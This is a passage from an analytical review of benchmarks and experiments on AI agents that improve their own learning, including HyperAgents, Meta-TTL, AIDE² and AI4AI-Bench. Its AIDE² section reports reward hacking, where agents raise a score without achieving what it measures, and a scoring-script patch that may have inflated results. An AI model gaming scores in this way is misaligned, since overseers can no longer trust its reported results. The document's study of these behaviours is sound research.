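In this analysis, metacognition is the filter that chooses and approves changes. It protects the learner if it enforces the cap, whether it belongs to the agent or to its designers. The proof doesn't refute Liu and van der Schaar, because it assumes that the data always come from the same source, and the case for metacognition rests largely on what happens when they don't. But the proof does show that control by the agent isn't sufficient. Liu and van der Schaar would agree, since they expect a fully autonomous agent to risk getting stuck in unproductive loops or drifting away from human values, and they recommend dividing the work between agents and people. A system that has to keep improving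 in unfamiliar fields with little human help will probably need some ability to revise how it learns, but this is a more modest claim than their title suggests.

Liu and van der Schaar suggest that one test of metacognition is how efficiently an agent learns a task it has never seen. Cross-trial benchmarks measure something close to this. But an agent with a good fixed routine for taking notes could score very well on such a test without ever assessing or changing how it learns.

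### What a cross-trial score can support

By itself, a cross-trial score can support only the claim that the product, meaning the agent together with the record it has kept, has become better at the kind of tasks in the sequence. That claim also requires a reliable grader and a comparison with the same agent working without its record. Within those limits the evidence can be strong, as with the average gain of 41 points in ReScopeBench's simulated workplaces.

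The same benchmarks could measure accumulation and repeatability, but not with a single score. The learning gain doesn't show whether the agent improved steadily or all at once. The full series of scores would, if the trials were equally difficult on average, because each score comes from a trial the agent hadn't seen before. Running several sequences from the same fresh start amounts to rerunning the learning process, so the spread of gains across sequences, which an average hides, would show how repeatable the learning is.

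A cross-trial score measures how well an agent learns. It cannot by itself show that the agent has made itself a better learner or that its improvements compound, but it could serve as the measurement in a swap test. An experimenter would give one copy of the initial agent the earlier version of its learning routine and another copy the later version, run both on the same sequences with the same budget, and compare the gains. The comparison of memory methods by Li and colleagues comes close to this design, except that people wrote all the methods.

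## Can the way an agent learns be improved?

Researchers can train an agent to learn better, or the agent can improve its own way of learning by rewriting it. DeepMind trained the Adaptive Agent using an outer loop designed by people, and several groups have since done something similar with language models. Only a change that an agent makes to its own improvement process could be a step in recursive self-improvement. Training by researchers still matters because it shows how much a better way of learning helps, and its effects are easier to measure.

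### Rewarding a whole sequence of games

Mittal and colleagues used LatentGym, their suite of text games with hidden structures, for training as well as testing. They call their method Cross-Task RL (reinforcement learning). In ordinary training, the model Qwen3-8B plays one game and is rewarded for its result. In Cross-Task RL, it plays ten games that share a hidden structure, with the earlier games in its context, and its reward is the total over all ten. The training algorithm has the model play several times, compares the rewards, and makes the choices from the better attempts more likely. A guess that slightly lowers the reward in game 1 but exposes the pattern can increase the total by raising the rewards in games 2 to 10.

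For each of six games, Mittal and colleagues trained one copy of the model on sequences and another on single games. They then froze the weights and had both copies play sequences of ten. The copies trained on sequences earned 39% more in total on average than those trained on single games, and 99% more than the untrained model. (In the table, the first-game rewards are estimates, worked back from the reported last-game rewards and percentage gains.)

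| Game | Total, trained on sequences | Total, trained on single games | First to last game, trained on sequences | First to last game, trained on single games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 5.78 | 3.36 | 0.36 to 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.31 |
| Mastermind | 7.13 | 5.12 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.51 |
| Hangman | 6.48 | 5.53 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Word ladders | 9.20 | 8.80 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.88 |
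| Stopping at the largest value | 7.60 | 7.07 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Wordle | 6.23 | 3.26 | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.62 to 0.24 |

Number guessing is the clearest case, because both copies start at about the same level and only the one trained on sequences improves. That copy still plays poorly, though. Halving the remaining range with each guess would earn at least 0.72 in each of these games, which is more than the trained copy averages in its last game.

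The advantage is largest in Wordle, at 91%, but for a different reason. The copy trained on single games starts slightly higher, and then its scores collapse. A player that learned nothing would have stayed level, so the growing record of earlier games probably hurt this copy's play, perhaps because it had never trained with such a long context. If the harness had cleared the context after each game and the copy had kept scoring as it did in its first game, it would have totalled about 6.2, the same as the copy trained on sequences. Applying the same estimate to all six games reduces the average advantage from 39% to about 17%. Cross-Task RL therefore partly teaches an agent to cope with a long record of earlier games, which is useful but is not the same as learning from them.

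### What carries over to new structures and new games

The copies trained on sequences also did better with hidden structures they had not seen in training. They beat the single-game copies by 26% on average and had the higher total in five of the six games. The exception was the game of stopping at the largest value, where the values in the held-out version always arrived in increasing order, so the player should always have waited for the last one. Over ten games, the average reward of the copy trained on sequences rose only from about 0.36 to 0.38, although a player that noticed the rule would earn 1. In training, the largest value had come first in one structure and second in another, so the model may have learned to stop early.

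A harder test leaves out a whole game. Mittal and colleagues trained the model on three games and tested it on a fourth:

| Held-out game | Total, trained | Total, untrained | Gain, trained | Gain, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 3.57 | 2.97 | −9% | −45% |
| Hangman | 5.65 | 4.68 | +5% | +33% |
| Word ladders | 5.15 | 4.58 | +4% | −11% |
| Stopping at the largest value | 4.84 | 4.76 | +32% | +24% |

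The trained model's total was 14% higher on average, but its gain from the first game to the last was not consistently larger than the untrained model's. In number guessing, both models got worse over the sequence, though the trained one declined less. In Hangman, the trained model gained less, partly because it started higher. Mittal and colleagues compare it only with the untrained model, so practice at text games in general could account for some of the higher totals. A model trained on single rounds of the same three games would be the right control.

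So Cross-Task RL supports the claim that the model is a better product and, within familiar games, a better learner. The evidence that it learns better in unfamiliar games is limited. It is also unclear how much the results would differ if the training were repeated, because the averages, which cover 50 sequences per hidden structure, only measure how consistently a trained copy plays.

Variety in training seems to help. A model trained on four games together scored 19% higher on average than models trained on sequences of only the game being tested. The type of feedback used in training also matters. Models that were given the right answer after every training game lost about half a point when the test feedback showed only whether they had succeeded, while models trained with this sparser feedback kept their scores when the feedback changed.

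### Training for the third attempt

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated attempts at one task. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts and has it write a reflection after each failure. During training, success on the second attempt counts for 60% as much as success on the first, and success on the third for 36%. A model can therefore afford to spend its first attempt finding things out. These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved, with the best of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods for comparison:

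| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

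On two of the three tasks, LaMer does worse at first and much better by the third attempt, as expected of a model that explores. But plain retrying could produce the same pattern. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 44.1% chance of success per attempt would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than LaMer did. The ordinary model gains little from retrying because it tends to play the same way each time, while LaMer's attempts are more varied. Varied attempts are valuable, but these success rates can't separate their effect from that of the reflections. Separating them would require testing the LaMer-trained model on retries without its record.

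### Meta-TTL: evolving the rule for updating an agent

The way a language model learns can also improve without any change to its weights. Suppose the support agent has a second model that reads each day's tickets and rewrites the agent's instructions. The second model has its own prompt, which might tell it to look for repeated mistakes or keep whatever worked. That prompt is the agent's rule for learning, and a search over alternative prompts can improve it.

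Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a search in *META-TTL*. In the inner loop, Gemini 3 Flash attempts a task several times, and after each trial GPT-5 rewrites its instructions according to the current rule. In the outer loop, a reflection model reads one of these sequences of trials, identifies where the rule led to poor advice, and proposes a new rule. The new rule replaces the old one if it produces better sequences on a set of validation tasks. The search rescales each task's scores before making this comparison, so that one easy task can't determine the result. Lou and colleagues froze the rule after 12 to 15 rounds, which cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark, and then tested it.

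They scored each sequence with a weighted average in which later trials count for more:

score = (1 × r₁ + 2 × r₂ + … + K × r_K) ÷ [(1 + 2 + … + K) × r_max]

where r₁ to r_K are the rewards in the K trials and r_max is the highest possible reward. An agent that fails three times and then succeeds fully three times gets 15 ÷ 21 = 71%. With the same results in reverse order, it gets 29%. An agent that starts high also scores well, but here every method uses the same model to do the tasks.

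| Test | Unoptimized rule | Learned rule | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventures used in training | 0.215 | 0.396 | 0.323 |
| New text adventures | 0.286 | 0.414 | 0.325 |
| New tasks on familiar websites | 0.567 | 0.693 | 0.619 |
| Tasks on new websites | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.728 |
| Customer service, airline | 0.633 | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.558 | 0.700 | 0.633 |
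| Customer service, telecom (new field) | 0.433 | 0.583 | 0.525 |

The learned rule has the best score in every row. Its largest advantage over the best other method is 23% on familiar kinds of task and 27% on unfamiliar ones. The 27% is the better evidence because it comes from three new text adventures, while the 23% comes from adventures that the search had used.

The comparison with the unoptimized rule is close to a swap test, because the same two models do the same tasks with the same number of trials and only the rule differs. The higher scores on new adventures, websites and service fields are therefore good evidence of a better improver. The learned rules are also readable and contain general advice about learning. One has the second model work out whether a repeated mistake came from bad instructions or from the agent ignoring good ones. Another has it keep the best known approach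 and try only small changes around it.

A rule also needs a capable model to follow it. When Qwen3-4B did the rewriting instead of GPT-5, training the rule raised the score on new adventures only from 0.168 to 0.232. A weight-training method with more than five times as many practice runs reached 0.174.

In Meta-TTL, a better rule makes the agent learn faster from its trials but does not change how the outer loop searches for the next rule. That loop stays as Lou and colleagues wrote it, so the agent is not improving itself recursively. The result supports a claim of improver gain but not of compounding.

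### How training can inflate an adaptation score

Training of this kind can also raise a score without making an agent a better learner. Suppose a company trains its support agent's note-writing on a thousand simulated companies, most of which have a permission switched off. The training might produce a routine that writes "check the permission first" regardless of what is in the tickets. The agent's learning curve would then rise sharply after its first note on similar companies, but the routine would be useless on companies with expired certificates.

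In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to read another's attempts at a batch of tasks and write it a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. They rewarded the first model according to how well the second did when it retried the same batch with the new prompt. A model trained on one type of task could simply memorize a good prompt for that type and repeat it at test time, so they tested the model on types of task it had not trained on. In a simulated household, for example, it trained on heating and cleaning objects and was tested on cooling them. It outperformed an untrained model on most of the held-out types, and in some cases the benefit extended to a different benchmark.

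Lou and colleagues saw something like the memorized prompt when they replaced their outer loop with GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer. The resulting rules contained many facts and solutions from particular games. GEPA got the best score on one of the three training games, but on new games it averaged 0.198, compared with 0.232 for Meta-TTL's loop.

The same problem affects published benchmarks. If a developer trains a model on LatentGym's games, its LatentGym score should rise, as Mittal and colleagues point out about their own totals. A higher score would be evidence of better learning in general only if the test games differed in kind from anything in the training. Outsiders usually can't check this for a commercial model.

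### HyperAgents: an improver that can edit itself

In Cross-Task RL and Meta-TTL, people built the machinery that improved the learner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe a system, HyperAgents, that puts the improver inside the program it improves (*Hyperagents*, March 2026, revised November 2026). A hyperagent is a Python program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as deciding whether a conference should accept a research paper. The meta agent, which is the improver, can read all the code and earlier test results and change any part of the program, including its own code.

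HyperAgents keeps every version that runs in an archive and chooses which one to edit next at random, with weights

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (a − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where a is the version's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working versions that already descend directly from it. A version level with the leaders has a weight of 0.5 at first and 0.1 after four descendants. One that scores 0.2 below the leaders but has no descendants has a weight of 0.12, so the search keeps returning to promising versions that it has neglected. In the main experiments the improver cannot change this formula, the tasks, the grader, the number of rounds or the underlying language model.

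To find out whether an editable improver helps, Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without permission for the improver to change. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with five runs per condition. One task was predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. The other was writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used walking forward, while the held-out task was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. These are median test scores with 95% confidence intervals:

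| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Editable improver | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Earlier system, tailored to each task by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The starting agent's score of zero on paper review is misleading. The agent failed because its answers were not in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the apparent gain of 0.710 comes from producing readable answers. The fixed improver usually failed to do this in 100 rounds. The robot result depends less on producing valid output, although many of the starting agent's reward functions did not run.

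Zhang and colleagues report that both differences between the editable and fixed improvers are significant at the 5% level. With five pairs of runs, a two-sided version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so they presumably used a one-sided version. The differences between the editable improver and the hand-tailored system were not significant. The editable improver was thus better than a simple fixed one, but perhaps no better than one that people had adapted to the job.

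These results are good evidence of a better product. They also support repeatability, since the confidence intervals come from five complete runs and stay well above the starting scores. They provide little evidence about accumulation, because only the best agent from each run was evaluated on the held-out test. They also don't show that the final improver is better than the original, because showing that requires a swap test.

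### The transfer test and imp@50

Zhang and colleagues measured the improver separately with a score they call improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver gets a starting task agent and may produce up to k new ones from it and its descendants. The improver itself stays fixed throughout. The best new agent, chosen on validation tasks, then takes a separate test:

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

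With 50 rounds, this is imp@50. An improver that raised a support agent's success rate from 50% to 62% would have an imp@50 of 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They also separated the improver from the task agent that had evolved with it:

| Improver | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
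|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The first and third rows form a swap test. Both improvers start from the same task agent and have the same number of rounds, and the evolved improver does far better on a kind of task it had not worked on before. The revised paper moves the improver without its task agent, which answers Chen and colleagues' objection to the earlier transfer experiment.

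The evolved improvers had added features that would help with almost any task. One kept a history of scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept written notes. In one, it wrote that version 55 of a paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh and version 64 was better balanced, and it suggested combining them. It later wrote that the next attempt had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers.

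It is hard to tell how much better the evolved improver is, because this test has the same flaw as the paper-review test. The original task agent scored zero at grading because its output was in the wrong format. Fixing the format lets the agent use the grading ability the language model already had, so much of the 0.620 may come from that one repair. The budget also counts only rounds. An improver can change how many times it calls the model within a round, up to a time limit, so the evolved one may have used more compute.

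Another experiment started with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people, which scored 0.670 on the test. After 200 rounds with an evolved improver that could keep editing itself, the best version scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, and the average size of the errors barely changed (0.178 to 0.175). The gain is much smaller when there is no format to repair. The experiment did not test the original improver on the same task, so it doesn't show whether the evolved one was better at improving a working agent.

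The most relevant test of compounding let both systems keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. The system that started from an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640 and the one that started from the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The evolved system improved faster early on but had lost most of its lead by the end. Both may have been near the limit of what the language model could do, which would hide a better improver. In any case, a comparison of only two starting points can't establish compounding. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

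### SelfImprove-Bench: how far do the gains reach?

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark by another group, later compared HyperAgents with two other methods that change an agent without changing its weights. ACE maintains a growing playbook of advice, and AHE rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and harness code. The agents worked through tasks from six games, two each for planning, reasoning and exploration. In the planning games, they ran a farm and built a deck of cards for combat. In the reasoning games, they worked out hidden rules in a text adventure and looked for mines on a board. In the exploration games, they collected resources in Minecraft and looked for the way out of a maze.

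After each new task, the method could revise the agent. The benchmark then measured how far the improvement reached, on a ladder from G0 to G4. G0 replays a task the agent has already done and compares its score with its score the first time. The other levels compare the final agent with the initial one on tasks it has not seen:

| Level | Test tasks | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
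| G0 | Replays of earlier tasks | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game for the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game for a different ability | 5 of 8 (HyperAgents only) |

Each case at levels G0 to G3 is one method on one game. Gains were common on new instances (G1), less common on harder ones (G2), and rarer still on the other game for the same ability (G3). The decline did not continue on games for a different ability, where HyperAgents, the only method tested, improved in 5 of 8 cases, compared with 2 of 6 at G3. At G0, scores surprisingly fell in 8 of 18 cases, even though the agent had already seen exactly the same task. An agent that has learned a useful general lesson can evidently lose something that worked on a particular task. Some of the falls were small enough to be noise, and the published scores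 have no error margins.

Transfer between games also depended on the direction. All three methods got better at finding mines after practice on the text adventure, but slightly worse at the text adventure after practice on finding mines. Practice on one game may do little to improve performance on another, even when the designers classify both as needing the same ability.

### The Headroom-Closed Index

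Xu and colleagues express gains as a share of the room for improvement, which they call the Headroom-Closed Index:

HCI = (score after − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before)

An agent that goes from 40 to 70 with a reference score of 100 closes half the gap, so its index is 50%. Dividing by the gap adjusts for how little an agent near the top can gain. But when the starting score is close to the reference, the gap is small, and small changes in score produce very large index values.

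In AHE's Minecraft replays, for example, the average score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, and the reported index is −179.4%. The published scores imply a reference score of about 1, so the index is roughly the change in score (−0.175) divided by the gap between the starting score and the reference (0.097). ACE's average also fell on its Minecraft replays, from 0.162 to 0.077, but its index is only −10.1%. AHE's fall was about twice as large as ACE's in points and nearly 18 times as large on the index, yet AHE still finished with more than nine times ACE's score.

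The index is undefined at the reference itself, where its denominator is zero. On harder Minecraft tasks, AHE fell from 1.000 to 0.600, the largest fall of any method at that level. The index therefore has no value for this fall, and an average of the available indices would leave it out.

An index of 100% means that the final score equalled the reference, which appears to be the best score any of the three methods reached, not necessarily a perfect one. HyperAgents reached 100% on new instances of the farm and combat games. Scores in these games can exceed 1, because the programs that calculate a good solution don't always find the best one. After practising combat, HyperAgents got an index of 109.2% on the farm game, higher than when it practised farming. The index is useful for comparing gains from moderate starting points, but readers also need the raw scores.

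### Better agents with an unchanged improver

On new instances, the refined agents also beat the general-purpose coding agents Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness in five of the six games. This is fair evidence that refinement produced better agents, though only for these games. It doesn't show whether gains accumulate, because the tests on new tasks include only the initial and final agents. It also doesn't show whether the improvement is repeatable, because there is only a single average before and after.

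To see what each method had changed, Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to split the final agents' revisions into 915 separate pieces of advice or code. About 88% concerned prompts and memory, 12% concerned the rest of the harness, and none concerned the improver. HyperAgents was allowed to edit its improver but kept no such edit in any of the six games.

HyperAgents had its largest success while its improver stayed as its designers had written it. In the combat game, it wrote a program that compared complete battle plans and chose the one that left the player healthiest, and its score on new instances rose from 0.597 to 1.433. The same system had added memory and score-tracking to its improver in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Because it changed its improver there but not here, it would be unsafe to infer from a system's design that it will improve its own improver.

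Xu and colleagues then applied the HyperAgents method to DeepSeek Harness and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. This time, between 20% and 45% of the retained changes were to the improver, depending on the model. With a DeepSeek model, the score on new combat tasks rose from 0.751 to 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver was fixed. About four-fifths of the gain therefore did not require changing the improver. The remaining fifth may come from a better improver or from luck, since this is one comparison on one game. A swap test of the original and final improvers on DeepSeek Harness would help distinguish between these explanations.

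## Measuring self-improvement through AI research work

Developers improve AI mainly through research and engineering, which includes designing training methods, writing code, running experiments and building the next model. Making an agent better at a card game does not produce a better language model. But if agents took over enough of the research and engineering, AI could improve AI even if no agent ever got better over a sequence of trials. Several groups therefore measure how well agents do AI research.

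Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, argue for measuring one part of AI research work, the design of training algorithms. An agent can speed up the training software, but only up to the limits of the hardware. It can also collect or generate training data, but the stock of human text is finite and each further gain takes more data than the last. A better training algorithm gets more ability out of the same computation in every later run, including the run that produces the next agent. Chi and colleagues conclude that if self-improvement compounds, most of the compounding has to come from algorithms.

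Defenders of cross-trial benchmarks can reply that research requires learning from experiments. One agent that Chi and colleagues tested had to remove weights from a finished model, and its first attempt left the model almost useless. The agent traced the fault to a step that overwrote the input to the model's first layer, and went on to get one of the best results on that task. But research also draws on existing knowledge. On another task, several agents replaced trial-and-error training with imitation of correct moves, a standard technique that they probably knew from pretraining. It remains to be shown how much learning from experiments contributes to research, and whether a test with potions or puzzles measures the same ability.

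### AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues' benchmark uses ten repositories of research code, each built around a different way of training or modifying a model. An agent has four hours and one graphics processor (GPU) to rewrite the code, and can check its ideas with an approximate measure that takes little compute. It then submits only the code. The benchmark runs this code from scratch for up to twelve hours, and a program that the agent could not access scores the resulting model. The benchmark runs and scores the original code in the same way, with the same hardware and time limit.

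The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. If the new code does no better than the original,

score = 0.1 × (result − uninformed) ÷ (original − uninformed)

and if it does better,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) ÷ (optimum − original)

where "uninformed" is the result for a model that knows nothing about the task. On one task, the original code produced a model that scored 42.4% on a test of following instructions, and an agent's version scored 62.2%. The agent therefore earned 0.1 + 0.9 × 19.8 ÷ 57.6 = 0.41.

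Six models at various reasoning settings made 290 attempts, and the mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent made the repository worse, although many of these scores were so close to 0.1 that chance could explain the difference.

The scale makes the agents look weaker than they are, because the optimum is often impossible to achieve. Reaching it would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a programming test on one task, and a model to predict every word of a text with certainty on another. The gains were also very uneven. Two tasks, the weight-removal task and one in which a model learns to solve puzzles over many turns, account for about 70% of the total margin above 0.1. The average on the other eight is about 0.12.

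Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 didn't change how the model learns, but altered things like training length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed the training objective, the feedback, the update rule or the data, and these averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without the puzzle task, the difference is smaller (0.182 against 0.128). Chi and colleagues warn that the stronger models made such changes more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the changes alone.

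The experimenters did control how much reasoning each model used. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues think more reasoning mainly makes agents willing to attempt these changes. But it also led to fewer unusable submissions and more experiments (a median of 16, up from 4, for the GPT-5.6 models), and either could have raised the scores.

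AI4AI-Bench doesn't test whether every later training run would benefit from an improved algorithm, which was the argument for measuring algorithms. The agents with perfect scores on the puzzle task generated puzzles, worked out the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. This is sensible, but it works only for problems where a program can find the right answer, and it would do little to help train a general model.

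Other research benchmarks leave different parts of the work to the agent. In PostTrainBench, agents turn a base model into a more useful one, and Chi and colleagues say that much depends on the choice of data and starting model. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the process, with six tasks that include training a small language model from scratch and building the software that serves a large one to users. Each result is compared with a human-built system on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks and scored 1.25 on an index that appears to put those systems at 1. The other ten agents averaged 0.60.

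The same agent can thus score poorly against a theoretical optimum and very well against existing software. (Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in AI4AI-Bench.) Most of the human-built systems are general-purpose, whereas an agent can tailor its design to a single model and workload. Beating those systems within a four-to-twelve-hour limit is impressive, but it doesn't show that the agent could replace the people who developed them.

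### Agents that rewrite research agents

AI4AI-Bench stops after one round of improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran many rounds with a system called AIDE². In its inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a measurable result until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's harness. HyperAgents also rewrites agents in this way, but AIDE² selects agents for their performance on a range of AI research tasks.

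The experiment had several useful controls. The research agent saw one set of scores while it worked, and the outer loop chose between versions using separate, private data. The budget covered both model calls and code execution, so a version could not win by spending more. The underlying models stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one. Srikanth and colleagues also compared the results with those of a commercial research agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

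In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-designed agent's 0.749. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself, since noise in the scores could lead to about four acceptances. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. On all four, the final agent did better than the original and at least as well as the human-designed one. Three covered familiar kinds of work, such as machine-learning competitions. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. On that benchmark, the final agent and one from the middle of the run found the same kind of improvement in all three attempts, while the original and human-designed agents did so at most once each. The mid-run agent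 beat the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the second half of the run improved the agent in general.

Many of the changes affected how the research agent learned from its own attempts. The original agent put the full record of its attempts into every prompt and always built on the best one so far. The final agent read a short summary and, when at least 15% of its attempts had failed, a few recurring error messages. It also divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. Its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts. This supports the reply that learning from experiments matters in research, although Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which changes produced the gains. One of the changes, a new rule for choosing the final solution, never altered the choice.

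The final agent also included a patch that stopped one task's faulty scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. But the patch may have raised the private score without making the agent better at research, which is another reason to rely on the outside benchmarks.

The final agent also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The test took programs that ran faster in isolation and checked whether they were still faster inside a real training run. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-designed agent, or about 21, 12 and 15 of 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive, but the difference of three cases between the final and human-designed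 agents could easily be chance.

The human-designed agent did all the rewriting during the eight-day run, so the improver did not change, despite the paper's title. Srikanth and colleagues then tried one of the discovered agents as the improver in the swap test, which was inconclusive. The discovered agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-designed one after about 40, but with only three runs each, this could be luck. The researchers also did not try the original research agent as an improver, so the result doesn't show whether the loop had improved on its starting point.

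*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan et al., 2026) let each new version of a system make the next round of changes to its own weights and harness. In a run aimed at improving knowledge, a small model's accuracy on factual questions rose from 82% to 85% and then 88%, but its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes instead and stayed the same throughout, factual accuracy reached 86.6%, so a system can achieve most of this gain without changing its improver. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026) had agents improve another model on five benchmarks, with a budget of $500 for each. Claude Opus 5 raised that model's score on a software-engineering test from 17.67% to 50.33%. Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether such improved systems are better at the next round of research.

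### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and argues that this requires evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several figures of this kind:

- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
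- The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

OpenAI has also published a chart of spending on coding agents. As Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

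These figures show that the laboratories use AI heavily and find it valuable, but not how much faster the next model arrives as a result. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the rating model misses the same errors as the model whose work it rates, the index could be too high.

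Anthropic also has a threshold for the effect on progress, a sustained twofold acceleration. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, from the same month, reports no such acceleration. The two measures are compatible. Suppose the index measured working time and Claude finished its 26% instantly, while everything else took as long as before. The whole would then take 74% of the original time, so progress would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half of the time. (Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger, and its own part takes time, so it could be smaller.)

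METR, an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, has tried an independent measure based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Six models started from a recent record and could each spend up to $10,000, enough at that rate to pay human experts for a speedup of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, but the estimate puts people and agents on the same scale, unlike a count of merged code.

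### When the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their simplified model it requires

(algorithmic return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from algorithms) > 1

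Each factor measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7 on that scale.

They estimate that a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.65 points, and that 10% more research effort eventually produces 10% more efficiency. The open question is how much each point adds to research productivity. If it adds 9%, the first gain of 10% leads to a further gain of 0.65 × 9% = 5.9%, which leads to a smaller one. The outcome is very different if each point adds more:

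| Added research productivity per point | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 15.4% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 16.9% | 22% |

In the first row, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 24%, so feedback more than doubles the original improvement. In the last row, each gain is larger than the one before. The dividing line between shrinking and growing gains is at about 15%.

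Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. They assume that AI had no clear effect on productivity in early 2025 and made researchers four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. But they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

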